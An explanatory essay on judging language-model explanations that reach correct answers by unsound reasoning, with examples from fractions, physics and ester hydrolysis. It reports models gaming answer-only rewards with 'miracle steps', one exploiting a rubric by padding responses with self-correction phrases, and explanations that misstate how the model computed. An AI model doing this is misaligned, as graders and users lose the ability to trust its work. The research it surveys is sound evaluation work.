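# Right answer, wrong reason: judging a language model's explanation when its final answer is correct

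## What makes the explanation of a correct answer unsound

A language model's answer can be right while its explanation is wrong. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but no rule of arithmetic allows that step. The same step turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the true value is 1/2. Apart from trivial cases such as 10/20, it works for only four fractions smaller than 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

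A marker who sees only "1/4" cannot know any of this. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fraction to illustrate what it calls numerical coincidence, one of six ways in which a small mathematical model reached correct answers by bad derivations.

### Grading the answer and the explanation separately

The final answer is the part of a response that a grader can compare with an answer key, such as a number, a letter or the product of a reaction. The explanation is whatever the response offers in support of that answer. Many current models also write out their working before the answer, in a reasoning trace that researchers often call a chain of thought. Users may never see this trace. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold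 the raw traces of their reasoning models. Graders outside those companies mostly have to work from the explanation or a summary of the trace.

An explanation is sound when its essential claims are true of the subject and together support the answer. It is unsound if either condition fails. An answer can be right or wrong and its explanation sound or unsound, which makes four combinations. The fraction 16/64 can illustrate all four.

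| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Divide top and bottom by 16, giving 1/4 | Cancel the 6s, giving 1/4 |
| **Wrong answer** | Divide top and bottom by 16, giving 1/4, then tick the box for 1/16 | Subtract 10 from top and bottom, giving 6/54, or 1/9 |

In the lower left box, "sound" means sound for the answer the working reached, not for the one the response finally gave, because true claims cannot support a false answer.

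Answer-only grading compares only the final answer with the key, so it gives the same mark to everything in the top row, including both the pupil who divides by 16 and the pupil who cancels the 6s. It also gives the same mark to everything in the bottom row, but there the marker at least knows that something went wrong. Physics teachers met this problem long before language models. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024), a review, points out that asking students how confident they are does not solve it, because a student can be confident of a correct answer for an incorrect reason. Two-tier tests therefore ask for the answer and the reason separately. *Proposal of an enriched three-tier test to assess learning risks in students* (2014) adds a rating of certainty, and uses "false positive" for a right answer with a poor justification and "false negative" for a good argument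 that ends in the wrong answer.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models. They gave each of 237 physics solutions one label for its final answer and another for its first false step. They call the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step the critical set; Mang and colleagues call such solutions false positives. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a slightly different problem, "solution hacking", in which a model gets the correct answer by guessing, searching or testing candidates instead of using the derivation that the question was meant to test.

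An answer key is enough to grade the answer, but grading the explanation takes someone who knows the subject. Two tools help apply that person's judgement to many responses. The first is a rubric, a list of separate pass-or-fail criteria written before grading. A rubric for 16/64 might ask whether each step keeps the value of the fraction unchanged, and whether the response shows its division. The first criterion is essential, meaning that a response that fails it has an unsound explanation, whatever else it gets right. The second tool is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's response, with or without a rubric. A judge can also be misled by a false explanation. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test in which one model gives a correct answer with a deliberately false explanation, without hinting that anything is wrong, and a second model has to decide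 whether the reasoning is wrong.

### Inverted, invented and misassigned

A mechanism is the causal sequence that produces an outcome. In chemistry, it is the order in which electrons move and bonds form and break. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the step-by-step sequence of elementary reactions that explains a transformation. The products alone may not reveal the mechanism. When hydroxide splits ethyl acetate, for example, they do not show which bond breaks. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "mechanism" to mean the circuits by which a network computes its output. Here, a "mechanistically wrong" explanation is one that misdescribes the reaction, the disease or the fraction, not the network's circuits.

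An explanation can get a mechanism wrong in different ways, and a grader has to look in a different place to find each kind of error.

An inverted explanation names the right elements but reverses a direction, an order, or cause and effect. Suppose the question is whether an ice cube floats in a glass of water, and the response is "Yes, because ice is denser than water." The answer is right and density is the right property, but the comparison is backwards. If ice were denser, the cube would sink. A grader can check for this error by working out which answer follows from the explanation alone.

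An invented explanation relies on a step, molecule, ion, effect or piece of evidence that does not exist. Suppose a model is asked whether a person in a coma can get up and walk, and it answers, "No, because the word stands for Cessation Of Motor Activity." The answer is correct, but the acronym is made up; the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep. The acronym is a wrong option in a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it. Checking the logic of an invented explanation may not reveal the error, because the conclusion can follow from the false claim, so somebody has to look up the claim itself.

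A misassigned mechanism is real but does not operate in the case at hand. For example, a response might correctly say that soda bread rises in the oven but attribute this to yeast, which ferments sugar and gives off gas. Yeast does raise most bread, but soda bread contains none, and its gas comes from baking soda reacting with the acid in buttermilk. Looking up how yeast works would not reveal the error, because a cookery book will confirm the description, so the grader has to check whether yeast is what raises soda bread.

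Yeadon and colleagues describe an example from their physics questions. One question asked, in part, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. A model correctly answered "down", but its explanation was that the amplitude decreases. The question was about frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 seems better labelled "misassigned", because cancelling is a real operation on common factors and the 6s are only digits. But a response that states a general rule about matching digits has arguably invented that rule. The explanation is unsound either way. Some unsound explanations contain no false mechanism. In what Mang and colleagues call a miracle step, a model goes through some confused working and then writes down the correct value. There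 is no mechanism to reverse or look up, and the explanation is unsound because its claims do not support the answer.

### What should not count as unsound

An explanation can be incomplete and still sound. For example, "Both numbers divide by 16, so it is 1/4" is sound even though it leaves out the division. Yeadon and colleagues follow this rule in their labels. They don't count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error merely because the justification is incomplete, but they do count an error if a model skips a derivation and gets the next step wrong. However, "It is 1/4 because it simplifies" does not meet the definition of sound, even though it contains nothing false, because it gives no support to 1/4 over any other fraction.

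A response can also use a valid method that differs from the reference solution. For example, it might simplify 16/64 by halving the numerator and denominator four times, or by converting the fraction to 0.25 and back. A rubric item that read "divides by 16" would wrongly fail both. The reference itself can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

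Ren and colleagues agree that a method is not wrong merely because it differs from the reference, but one of their own cases shows how hard this principle is to apply. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidate sets until one matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test, and they object that the model verified only that its candidate matched the product. But a whole number factors into primes in only one way, so any set of primes with the right product must be the answer, and the explanation is sound by the definition used here. Their objection is really to the question, which a search can solve, and a grader should record it that way.

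Some errors don't affect the answer. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that computes x = −5 instead of 5 in a problem that asks only for the absolute value of x. They count the response as a false positive, which seems too strict for judging an explanation. A workable test is to correct the error and see whether the rest of the explanation still supports the answer. It does when x is changed to 5. It doesn't in the response that cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, because without the cancellation no step connects the two fractions.

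Most of the 24 cases that Yeadon and colleagues found would pass this test. Eight of the errors were in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were errors of calculation or algebra too small to change the result. Only two undermined the argument itself. One was the violin case. In the other, the question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14, and the model argued that every non-zero value occurs exactly twice. The count was right because there are two distinct values, about 11.79 and 11.85, and both are below 14. The error resembles a numerical slip, but without the false claim about pairs, the model had no reason to count two.

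### Sound and faithful

An explanation is faithful when it reports what led the model to its answer, whether or not its claims about the subject are true. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness causally. A faithful explanation identifies the factors that mattered in the model's computation and correctly describes how they relate, but it need not list every internal operation.

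A sound explanation can be unfaithful. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. That is a correct way to add, but the researchers had also traced the computation inside the network and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account.

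An explanation can also be faithful but unsound, as when a pupil really does cancel the 6s and says so. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, interviewed a twelve-year-old who turned fractions into decimals by adding the top to the bottom and inserting a decimal point. By this method, 4/11 and 11/4 are both 1.5. Benny could explain the procedure, applied it consistently and did not change it under questioning, so he was very probably reporting what he did, even though the procedure is wrong. Shen and colleagues likewise told their annotators to label a model's chain of thought faithful if it truthfully represents the model's reasoning, even where that reasoning contains errors. The annotators could not observe the reasoning itself, however, so their labels rest on signs in the text.

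The terms "sound" and "faithful" do not have settled meanings. Barez and colleagues list soundness as one of four requirements for a faithful explanation, though not a strict one, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. It is more practical to keep soundness and faithfulness separate, because they call for different evidence. A chemist with a textbook can judge from the response alone whether an explanation is sound, but judging whether it is faithful requires experimenting on the model or looking inside it. So a grader who finds an inverted explanation knows that it is wrong, but not yet whether the model reached its answer that way.

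### Who is harmed

An unsound explanation does little harm if the answer is easy to check and no one reads the explanation. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in a Quanta Magazine essay that scientists make good use of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, without knowing what associations it relies on. She still wants models to be right for the right reason, so that people can trust them. The harm starts when someone uses the explanation, or treats the model's score as evidence of more than correct answers.

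Readers who want to learn from an explanation are the most exposed, because its style doesn't show whether it is sound. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models' responses to one medical question. The responses have the same length, form and confident tone, but differ on a single anatomical fact. The false fact led to a wrong answer here, so the answer key exposes it. When the answer is right, the key appears to confirm the explanation, and the reader goes on to apply a rule that seems to work to 12/24.

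Chemists use a reaction's mechanism to predict what will happen with a different solvent or a bulkier molecule, and that prediction depends on knowing which atom attacks which. In *oMeBench* (2025), a benchmark of organic reaction mechanisms, an expert faults one model's mechanism because a nitrogen atom attacks where a carbon atom should. A chemist who relied on that mechanism could spend weeks modifying the wrong part of the molecule.

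The evaluator's mistake is to infer an ability from a score, as Benny's teacher did. His course let pupils work alone and move on when they scored 80 percent on a test, which an aide marked against a key with one answer per problem. Benny completed more units than almost anyone in his class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics. The aide also marked correct answers wrong when they didn't match the key, such as 2/4 where the key had 1/2. Nobody at the school had discovered Benny's rules for decimals, because the course didn't require anyone to ask him how he got his answers.

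## How often it happens and why

Published figures for how often a correct answer comes with a flawed explanation range from about 1% to nearly 70%. Stronger models seem to make fewer of these errors, but much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted, who graded the responses and which questions they chose. The most useful figure for a grader is the unsound-when-correct rate, which is the share of responses with a correct final answer whose explanation is unsound. If a model answers 80 questions correctly and 20 of those explanations are unsound, the rate is 25%, regardless of how many other questions the model got wrong.

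Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can easily mark final answers. A chemist can learn from it what makes wrong reasoning behind a correct answer more or less common, but not how often it happens in questions about reaction mechanisms.

### Six kinds of flawed solution

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning and then studied it. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-reward responses more likely. Here the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the working was not scored.

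The trained model then answered 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks, four times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad solutions had still reached the right answer. Four annotators, all doctoral students with substantial training in mathematics, went through the solutions themselves and set aside four problems they could not judge with confidence. They also corrected the list, which ended up with six types.

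| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, which it happens not to be |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is |
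| Miracle step | 21 | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which is correct |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be true of the triangle with the largest area |
| Error irrelevant to the answer | 15 | Rounds too early, but the question asks for only one decimal place, so the error does not show |

One coincidence is easy to miss. A point goes through six rounds of the same three moves: reflect it in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. A correct solution undoes all six rounds, or 18 moves. The model mistook each move for a whole round and undid only six moves, or two rounds. It still gave the right starting point, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return a point to where it was, so six rounds do too. The model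 never mentioned this. If the question had specified five rounds, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

Not all six error types make an explanation unsound in the sense used here. The test proposed earlier is whether the rest of the explanation still supports the answer once a grader corrects the error. Most of the 15 irrelevant errors should pass, as should many of the 34 neglected preconditions, where adding a condition such as "x is not zero" repairs the argument. These two types make up 49 of the 131 cases. Miracle steps fail the test. Someone marking proofs and someone grading explanations could therefore report quite different rates for the same solutions.

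### Why published rates differ

The error rate depends on whether it counts steps or whole responses. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, took 1,000 solutions by another small model, Qwen3-8B, and had a model judge mark every step. The 388 solutions with a correct answer contained 1,928 steps, and the judge marked 350 of them (18.2%) wrong. Those 350 steps were spread across 194 solutions, or 50% of the 388. The 50% figure is closer to an unsound-when-correct rate, but it is probably too high, because a single slip in a side remark is enough to put a solution among the 194.

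*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports some of the highest figures. It covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on school word problems, science questions, and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Between 50% and 69% of the correct outputs had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The range was 44% to 84% when each model's results were separated by task. In Advani's example, a model asked to find 15% of 80 says it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then gives the product as 12. That answer is correct only because the model chose the wrong multiplier and then miscalculated the product, which should be 16.

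These figures depend on a threshold. Three model judges scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed. A ten-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if all the other steps depend on that one. By this rule, a ten-step account of how hydroxide splits ethyl acetate would pass if its only error was naming the wrong bond as the one that breaks. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 before choosing 0.8, and acknowledges that an average can miss a failure of the whole argument. The judges agreed with one another reasonably well (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but that doesn't show that an expert would have agreed with them.

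Mang and colleagues had both Gemini 2.5 Pro and their annotators judge 859 solutions with correct final answers, from two versions of their model. The annotators rejected 304 of the solutions (35%) and Gemini rejected 388 (45%). Gemini caught all but nine of the solutions that the annotators rejected, but it also rejected 93 that they accepted. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations and cite a precision of 98.1%, but that figure is the share of Gemini's acceptances that the annotators agreed with. The annotators agreed with only 76% of its rejections.

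Human annotators also disagree about errors. In a pilot for their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators label the same 18 solutions. On average, two annotators agreed 86% of the time about whether a solution contained an error, and 43% of the time about which step was the first false one. A rate based on whether solutions contain an error is therefore more reproducible than one based on where the first error occurs.

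The choice of questions can matter even more than the choice of grader. With the same models and annotators, Mang and colleagues' annotators rejected 44 of 316 correct answers (14%) on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks for these models, and 124 of 236 (53%) on the olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in worked solutions, shows the same pattern with other models. The share of correct answers with a wrong step was 3.5% on school word problems, 18.8% and 32.2% on two harder sets, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest. Difficult questions usually need longer solutions, which leave more room for error, and a model that can't find a sound solution may still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

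Mang and colleagues' best-known comparison takes this selection much further. To find out whether the leading models of 2025 made the same errors as their small model, they gave four of them one attempt at each question in a 32-question challenge set and had annotators check the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed solutions among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
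| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The table shows that strong models also made these errors, but not how often they do so in general. The set includes only questions that the small model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and whose correct answers all came with flawed solutions. That rule selects hard questions on which a flawed derivation can still reach the right answer. The shares would very likely be lower on ordinary questions.

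The samples are also small. GPT-5 had 4 flawed solutions out of 29, so the 95% confidence interval for its flaw rate runs from about 6% to 31%, even for questions of this kind. The annotators sometimes found o4-mini's solutions too terse to assess easily, which may have raised its count of flawed solutions. The marking was also strict. On one geometry question, the annotators faulted all four models for not considering the different orders in which four points could lie on a line, which might be a gap in the proof but not a false claim.

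### Current models

The most direct measurement on models from 2026 gives a much lower rate, at least for errors that matter. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 154 correct answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of these, 24 (16%) contained a false step, and two (1.3%) had an error that undermined the argument. The rate differs twelvefold depending on which errors count as flaws, even with the same responses and graders.

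The 1.3% figure is more relevant for judging explanations, but it rests on two cases, so the true rate on such questions could be several times higher. The labels were also hard to settle. Physicists and a pair of debating models labelled the solutions separately and agreed on whether an error was present only 79% of the time. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. Yeadon and colleagues also removed every multiple-choice question, where a model can be right by guessing.

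Errors in the answer key can distort a rate too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and kept only 116 of 202. If the key is wrong, a bad solution that matches it counts as a correct answer with a flawed explanation, while a sound solution with the true answer counts as wrong and drops out of the calculation. Both effects raise the unsound-when-correct rate. Yeadon and colleagues avoided much of this problem by correcting the key for 14 of the 79 questions they used. Ren and colleagues report a much higher figure from the same exam, 37.4% for solution hacking (compared with 2.2% on common problems), but it measures how often the model bypassed the intended derivation, not how often its explanation was unsound.

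Outside mathematics and physics, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions of technical terms. GPT-5.2 spotted 96.1% of them with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. Its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on, but some contained mistakes with it off, a difference that grading only the answers would have missed.

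Older studies also found that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the working. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy on one set of problems, but only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, noticeably fewer than for the other two. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models gave steadily more correct answers, but the gains were weaker when the steps also had to be valid. The most common fault was a logical gap. Both studies graded solutions as proofs, so they failed some that were incomplete but would pass as sound explanations.

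### Where the right answer comes from

When the working doesn't lead to the answer, the model must have got it some other way. To investigate, Mang and colleagues made their small model give the final answer without any steps. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable outputs instead of only one, and checked whether the correct answer was among the top 64. They found it there for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

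The model often has some access to the answer before it writes any working, and more often where a miracle step occurs. Mang and colleagues think memorisation probably contributes. Training data may include competition questions with their answers, and a model could remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the derivation. It would then write some confused working and jump to the number it remembers.

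Blind guessing can't account for these results. Every answer in AIME, an American competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench answers can be formulas or functions, which are much harder to guess, yet the model did about as well there. Easy problems are also an unlikely explanation for the results on the competition questions, because Mang and colleagues report that the model solves these less than 20% of the time in a single attempt, even when it writes out its working. Easy problems are a more plausible explanation for the MATH500 results.

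Educated guessing is harder to rule out. For one AIME problem whose answer is 540, Mang and colleagues list 13 of the model's 64 candidates, including 600, 900, 960 and 1200. They take the wide, problem-specific spread of such lists as a sign that the model draws on relevant knowledge. But nine of the 13 are multiples of 60, and five can't be AIME answers because they are above 999. The model seems more likely to have worked out roughly what sort of number to expect than to have remembered the answer.

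The difference between 83% and 63% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The taxonomy contains only 21 miracle steps, so if the probe used those cases, two or three problems could change the gap considerably. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as a correlation. A better test would use problems written after the model's training data was collected. If memory is the main cause, miracle steps should be much rarer there.

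Giving a model the correct answer does not seem to be enough to fix its reasoning. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answer and asked them to find the faulty steps in worked solutions. Having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the models wrote their own reasoning, having the answer raised automatic quality scores for all four on one set of reading questions but made no consistent difference on two other sets. Ling and colleagues conclude that flawed reasoning doesn't come from uncertainty about the answer. Their main test supports this only indirectly, because it measured how well models find errors, not how well they explain.

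Some flaws come from missing knowledge. When Advani gave small models the relevant facts, their reasoning scores rose substantially on questions that combine several documents, but hardly at all on science questions. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because Advani supplied exactly the right passages and a real search tool would often fail to do so. Asking the models to criticise their own reasoning tended to lower the scores slightly.

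In other cases the model has the knowledge but does not apply it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write formal proofs that a program could check. The models often made logical errors in their proofs that they could recognise when shown the same inference on its own. A grader who finds an impossible step in a model's explanation of a reaction therefore can't assume that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because it may identify the step as impossible if asked about it separately.

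### Rewarding the solution as well as the answer

Training can make this worse. If only the final answer is rewarded, a solution that jumps to a remembered number gets the same reward as a proper derivation, so training does not favor the derivation. Mang and colleagues tested this by retraining the same small model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, designed to accept any valid method. They then trained a second small model to score solutions against the rubrics, and used its scores in place of the reward for a correct answer.

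Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell by about half, and unverified assumptions by about a fifth. Because the training was otherwise the same, this is fairly good evidence that rewarding only the answer had encouraged these errors. But the counts exclude flawed solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because a rubric reward could not have discouraged those, so the 71% covers only the miracle steps that the rubrics could detect.

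Pass@1024 gives a model 1,024 attempts at each question and counts the question as solved if at least one attempt ends in the correct answer. Lucky guesses can raise this score considerably. A program that picked 1,024 random numbers from 0 to 999 for each AIME question would score about 64% on average. Verified Pass@1024 counts a question only if at least one attempt has both the correct answer and a solution that Gemini, acting as the judge, accepts. On AIME 2024, the verified score rose from 26.7% with the answer-only reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward.

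The gap between the standard and verified scores shrank from 31.2 points to 21.3. On roughly a fifth of the questions, the retrained model reached the correct answer at least once, but Gemini accepted none of the solutions that led to it. Some of those rejections were probably too harsh, since Gemini rejected many solutions that the annotators accepted.

Single attempts showed less improvement. In the sample that the annotators checked by hand, the share of correct answers with a flawed solution fell only from 38% to 33%. It hardly changed by Gemini's verdicts, going from 46% to 45%. The model gave more correct answers after the new training, so the number of correct answers with sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. The mix of flaws also changed, with errors that did not affect the answer rising from 67 to 118, probably because the model now wrote longer solutions. One such error appeared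 in a new response to the puzzle about the moving point. The model correctly worked out that two rounds cancel, used this to find the starting point, and then made a mistake in an unnecessary final check. A count of flawed solutions would show no improvement over the earlier response, although the explanation had gone from unsound to sound.

Xie and colleagues argue that a single rubric score for a whole solution is still too coarse, because good and bad steps earn the same reward. They trained Qwen3-8B with a separate reward for each step and tested it on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. It answered 14 correctly, and every step in those 14 solutions was correct, according to a model judge. When trained with a single rubric score, the model answered 12 correctly, and 10 of those solutions had no wrong steps. The difference is only two flawed solutions, and the model's four correct answers before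 this training had no wrong steps either, so these results are weak evidence about how often the new method produces unsound explanations.

The same study showed more clearly that models can learn to exploit a rubric. The single score rewarded visible checking, and the model trained on it used about 25 phrases of self-correction per response, up from about one before training. Nearly half of its responses looped, and 24% of those were right, compared with 53% of the rest.

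## Choosing reaction questions that expose a wrong mechanism

Textbook questions usually ask for the products of a reaction, and a wrong mechanism often gives the same products as the right one. The mechanism in *oMeBench* that had the wrong atom attacking still ended in the correct structure. To expose such an error, a question writer has to also ask about something that the right and wrong mechanisms predict differently.

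### Four responses to one question

Most organic mechanisms describe where pairs of electrons go. A nucleophile donates a pair of electrons to form a new bond, and an electrophile accepts the pair. A leaving group breaks away from a molecule with the electrons from its old bond. An intermediate forms in one step and reacts in a later one, so it isn't among the final products.

Suppose the question is "What does ethyl acetate give with aqueous hydroxide, and how?" Ethyl acetate has the structure CH₃–C(=O)–O–CH₂CH₃. The carbon double-bonded to oxygen is the carbonyl carbon. The single-bonded oxygen links it to an ethyl group, CH₂CH₃, which makes the compound an ester. An online course from Lumen Learning says that ethyl acetate and sodium hydroxide give sodium acetate and ethanol. The sodium takes no part in the reaction, so the answer key is "acetate and ethanol".

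The four responses below are illustrations, not the output of any model.

| Response | Products | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acetate and ethanol | Hydroxide attacks the carbonyl carbon, giving a tetrahedral intermediate. Ethoxide leaves. A proton then moves from acetic acid to ethoxide. |
| B | Acetate and ethanol | Hydroxide attacks the ethyl carbon next to the oxygen and displaces acetate. |
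| C | Acetate and ethanol | The electron-rich carbonyl carbon attacks the electron-poor hydroxide, giving a tetrahedral intermediate. Ethoxide leaves. A proton then moves from acetic acid to ethoxide. |
| D | Acetic acid and ethoxide | Hydroxide attacks the carbonyl carbon, giving a tetrahedral intermediate. Ethoxide leaves. |

Response A is sound and follows the mechanism in OpenStax's *Chemistry of Esters*. The double-bonded oxygen draws electrons away from the carbonyl carbon, so the carbon is the electrophile and hydroxide is the nucleophile. As they bond, a pair of electrons from the double bond moves onto the oxygen. The carbon now has single bonds to four groups, so chemists call the intermediate tetrahedral. The double bond then re-forms and pushes out the leaving group, ethoxide (CH₃CH₂O⁻). Ethoxide is a strong base, so it takes a proton from the acetic acid, which leaves acetate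 and ethanol. Hydroxide can also take that proton.

The single-bonded oxygen is between the carbonyl carbon and the ethyl group. Under A it separates from the carbonyl carbon, and under B from the ethyl group. B is a well-known mechanism assigned to the wrong conditions. According to Organic Chemistry Data's *Ester Cleavage Mechanisms*, chloride and bromide salts split ethyl esters this way in solvents such as dimethyl sulfoxide, while hydroxide commonly attacks the carbonyl carbon. Which bond breaks also depends on the ester. The chemist Henry Rzepa (2013), in *The mechanism of ester hydrolysis via alkyl oxygen cleavage*, describes breaking the bond on the alkyl side as much rarer, but notes that tert-butyl acetate does it in water.

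C is an inverted explanation. It has the right intermediate, leaving group and order of steps, but it reverses the electron flow in the first step. Hydroxide carries a negative charge and has electron pairs to donate, so it can't be the electron-poor partner.

Unlike B and C, D gives an explanation that is entirely true, but it stops one step early. It leaves out the reaction between acetic acid and ethoxide, which would happen at once because acetic acid is about a hundred billion times as strong an acid as ethanol. Grading against an answer key would fail D and pass B and C, even though D correctly describes which atom attacks and which bond breaks.

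Whether D's error is visible depends on how the question is worded. Chemists often add hydrochloric acid after the hydrolysis, which turns acetate into acetic acid and would turn any ethoxide into ethanol. If the question asks for the products after this step, a response can skip the proton transfer and still give the right answer. The question should therefore ask for the products before the acid is added.

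The question writer also needs to know which departures from A are acceptable. Some chemists doubt that hydroxide itself attacks the carbonyl carbon. *A Greatly Under-Appreciated Fundamental Principle of Physical Organic Chemistry* supports a different first step, in which hydroxide takes a proton from a water molecule and the water's oxygen bonds to the carbon. *Presence or absence of a novel charge-transfer complex in the base-catalyzed hydrolysis* cites a kinetic study of ethyl acetate itself as evidence for the same step. Graders should accept this version too, and follow-up questions should allow for it.

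### Following the oxygen atom

Oxygen-18 is a heavier form of oxygen that takes part in the same reactions as ordinary oxygen, and chemists can detect it by mass spectrometry. A possible follow-up question is therefore which product contains oxygen-18 at the end if the hydroxide contains it at the start. Under A, the hydroxide's oxygen bonds to the carbonyl carbon and stays there, so the oxygen-18 ends up in acetate. Under B, the same oxygen bonds to the ethyl group, so the oxygen-18 ends up in ethanol.

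The question should specify that the water is labelled too. Hydroxide and water constantly exchange protons, so labelled hydroxide in ordinary water would soon become labelled water, and most of the hydroxide attacking the ester would be unlabelled. Labelling the water also makes the answer the same whether hydroxide or a water molecule attacks the carbon, so a model that uses the accepted alternative to A can still answer correctly.

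OpenStax describes an experiment that put the label in the ester instead of the hydroxide. The ester was ethyl propanoate, which has one more carbon than ethyl acetate, with oxygen-18 in the single-bonded position. After hydrolysis in aqueous sodium hydroxide, all the label was in the ethanol. The oxygen had therefore stayed attached to the ethyl group, as A requires, whereas under B it would have ended up in the propanoic acid. The original labelling experiment, reported in Polanyi and Szabo's *On the mechanism of hydrolysis* (1934), used amyl acetate, another close relative of ethyl acetate.

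A grader has to check which version of the question the model answered, because "the label ends up in ethanol" is right if the label starts in the ester but wrong if it starts in the hydroxide.

Research chemists still face the same ambiguity. *Goniodomic Acid, a Transient Oxirane Intermediate* concerns an algal toxin that water splits open at an ester group. The reaction in ordinary water gave no evidence of which of two bonds in that group had broken, so the researchers compared it with the reaction in oxygen-18 water.

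A model may give the correct result of the isotope test without being able to work it out, because the test is a textbook exercise. Pearson publishes a version that names the Russian chemist D. N. Kursanov and asks which products contained the label. One way to avoid this problem is to ask the same question about a compound that behaves differently. Lauder, Wilson and Zerner (1961), in *Studies on Esters of Sulphuric Acid*, used oxygen-18 water to find out which bond breaks in diethyl sulphate and two similar compounds. In both acid and alkali, almost 100% of the breaks were between the oxygen and the alkyl group, so with diethyl sulphate the water's label ends up in ethanol. A model that has memorised "the label goes to the acid, not the alcohol" will get diethyl sulphate wrong, even though it gets ethyl acetate right.

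The isotope test can't expose C. The electrons in C move the wrong way, but the same atoms bond to each other as in A, so the label also ends up in acetate. Exposing C takes a question whose answer depends on which reactant is short of electrons. One option is to ask whether the ester reacts with hydroxide faster or slower when fluorine replaces the three hydrogens on its acetate side. Fluorine draws electrons away from the carbonyl carbon, which should speed up the reaction if that carbon accepts electrons, as in A, and does speed it up, whereas it would slow the reaction down if the carbon donated electrons, as in C.

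But the fluorine question can't expose B, because fluorine also makes the acid part a better leaving group, so B predicts a faster reaction too. The table shows what each explanation predicts, with the correct answers in the row for A.

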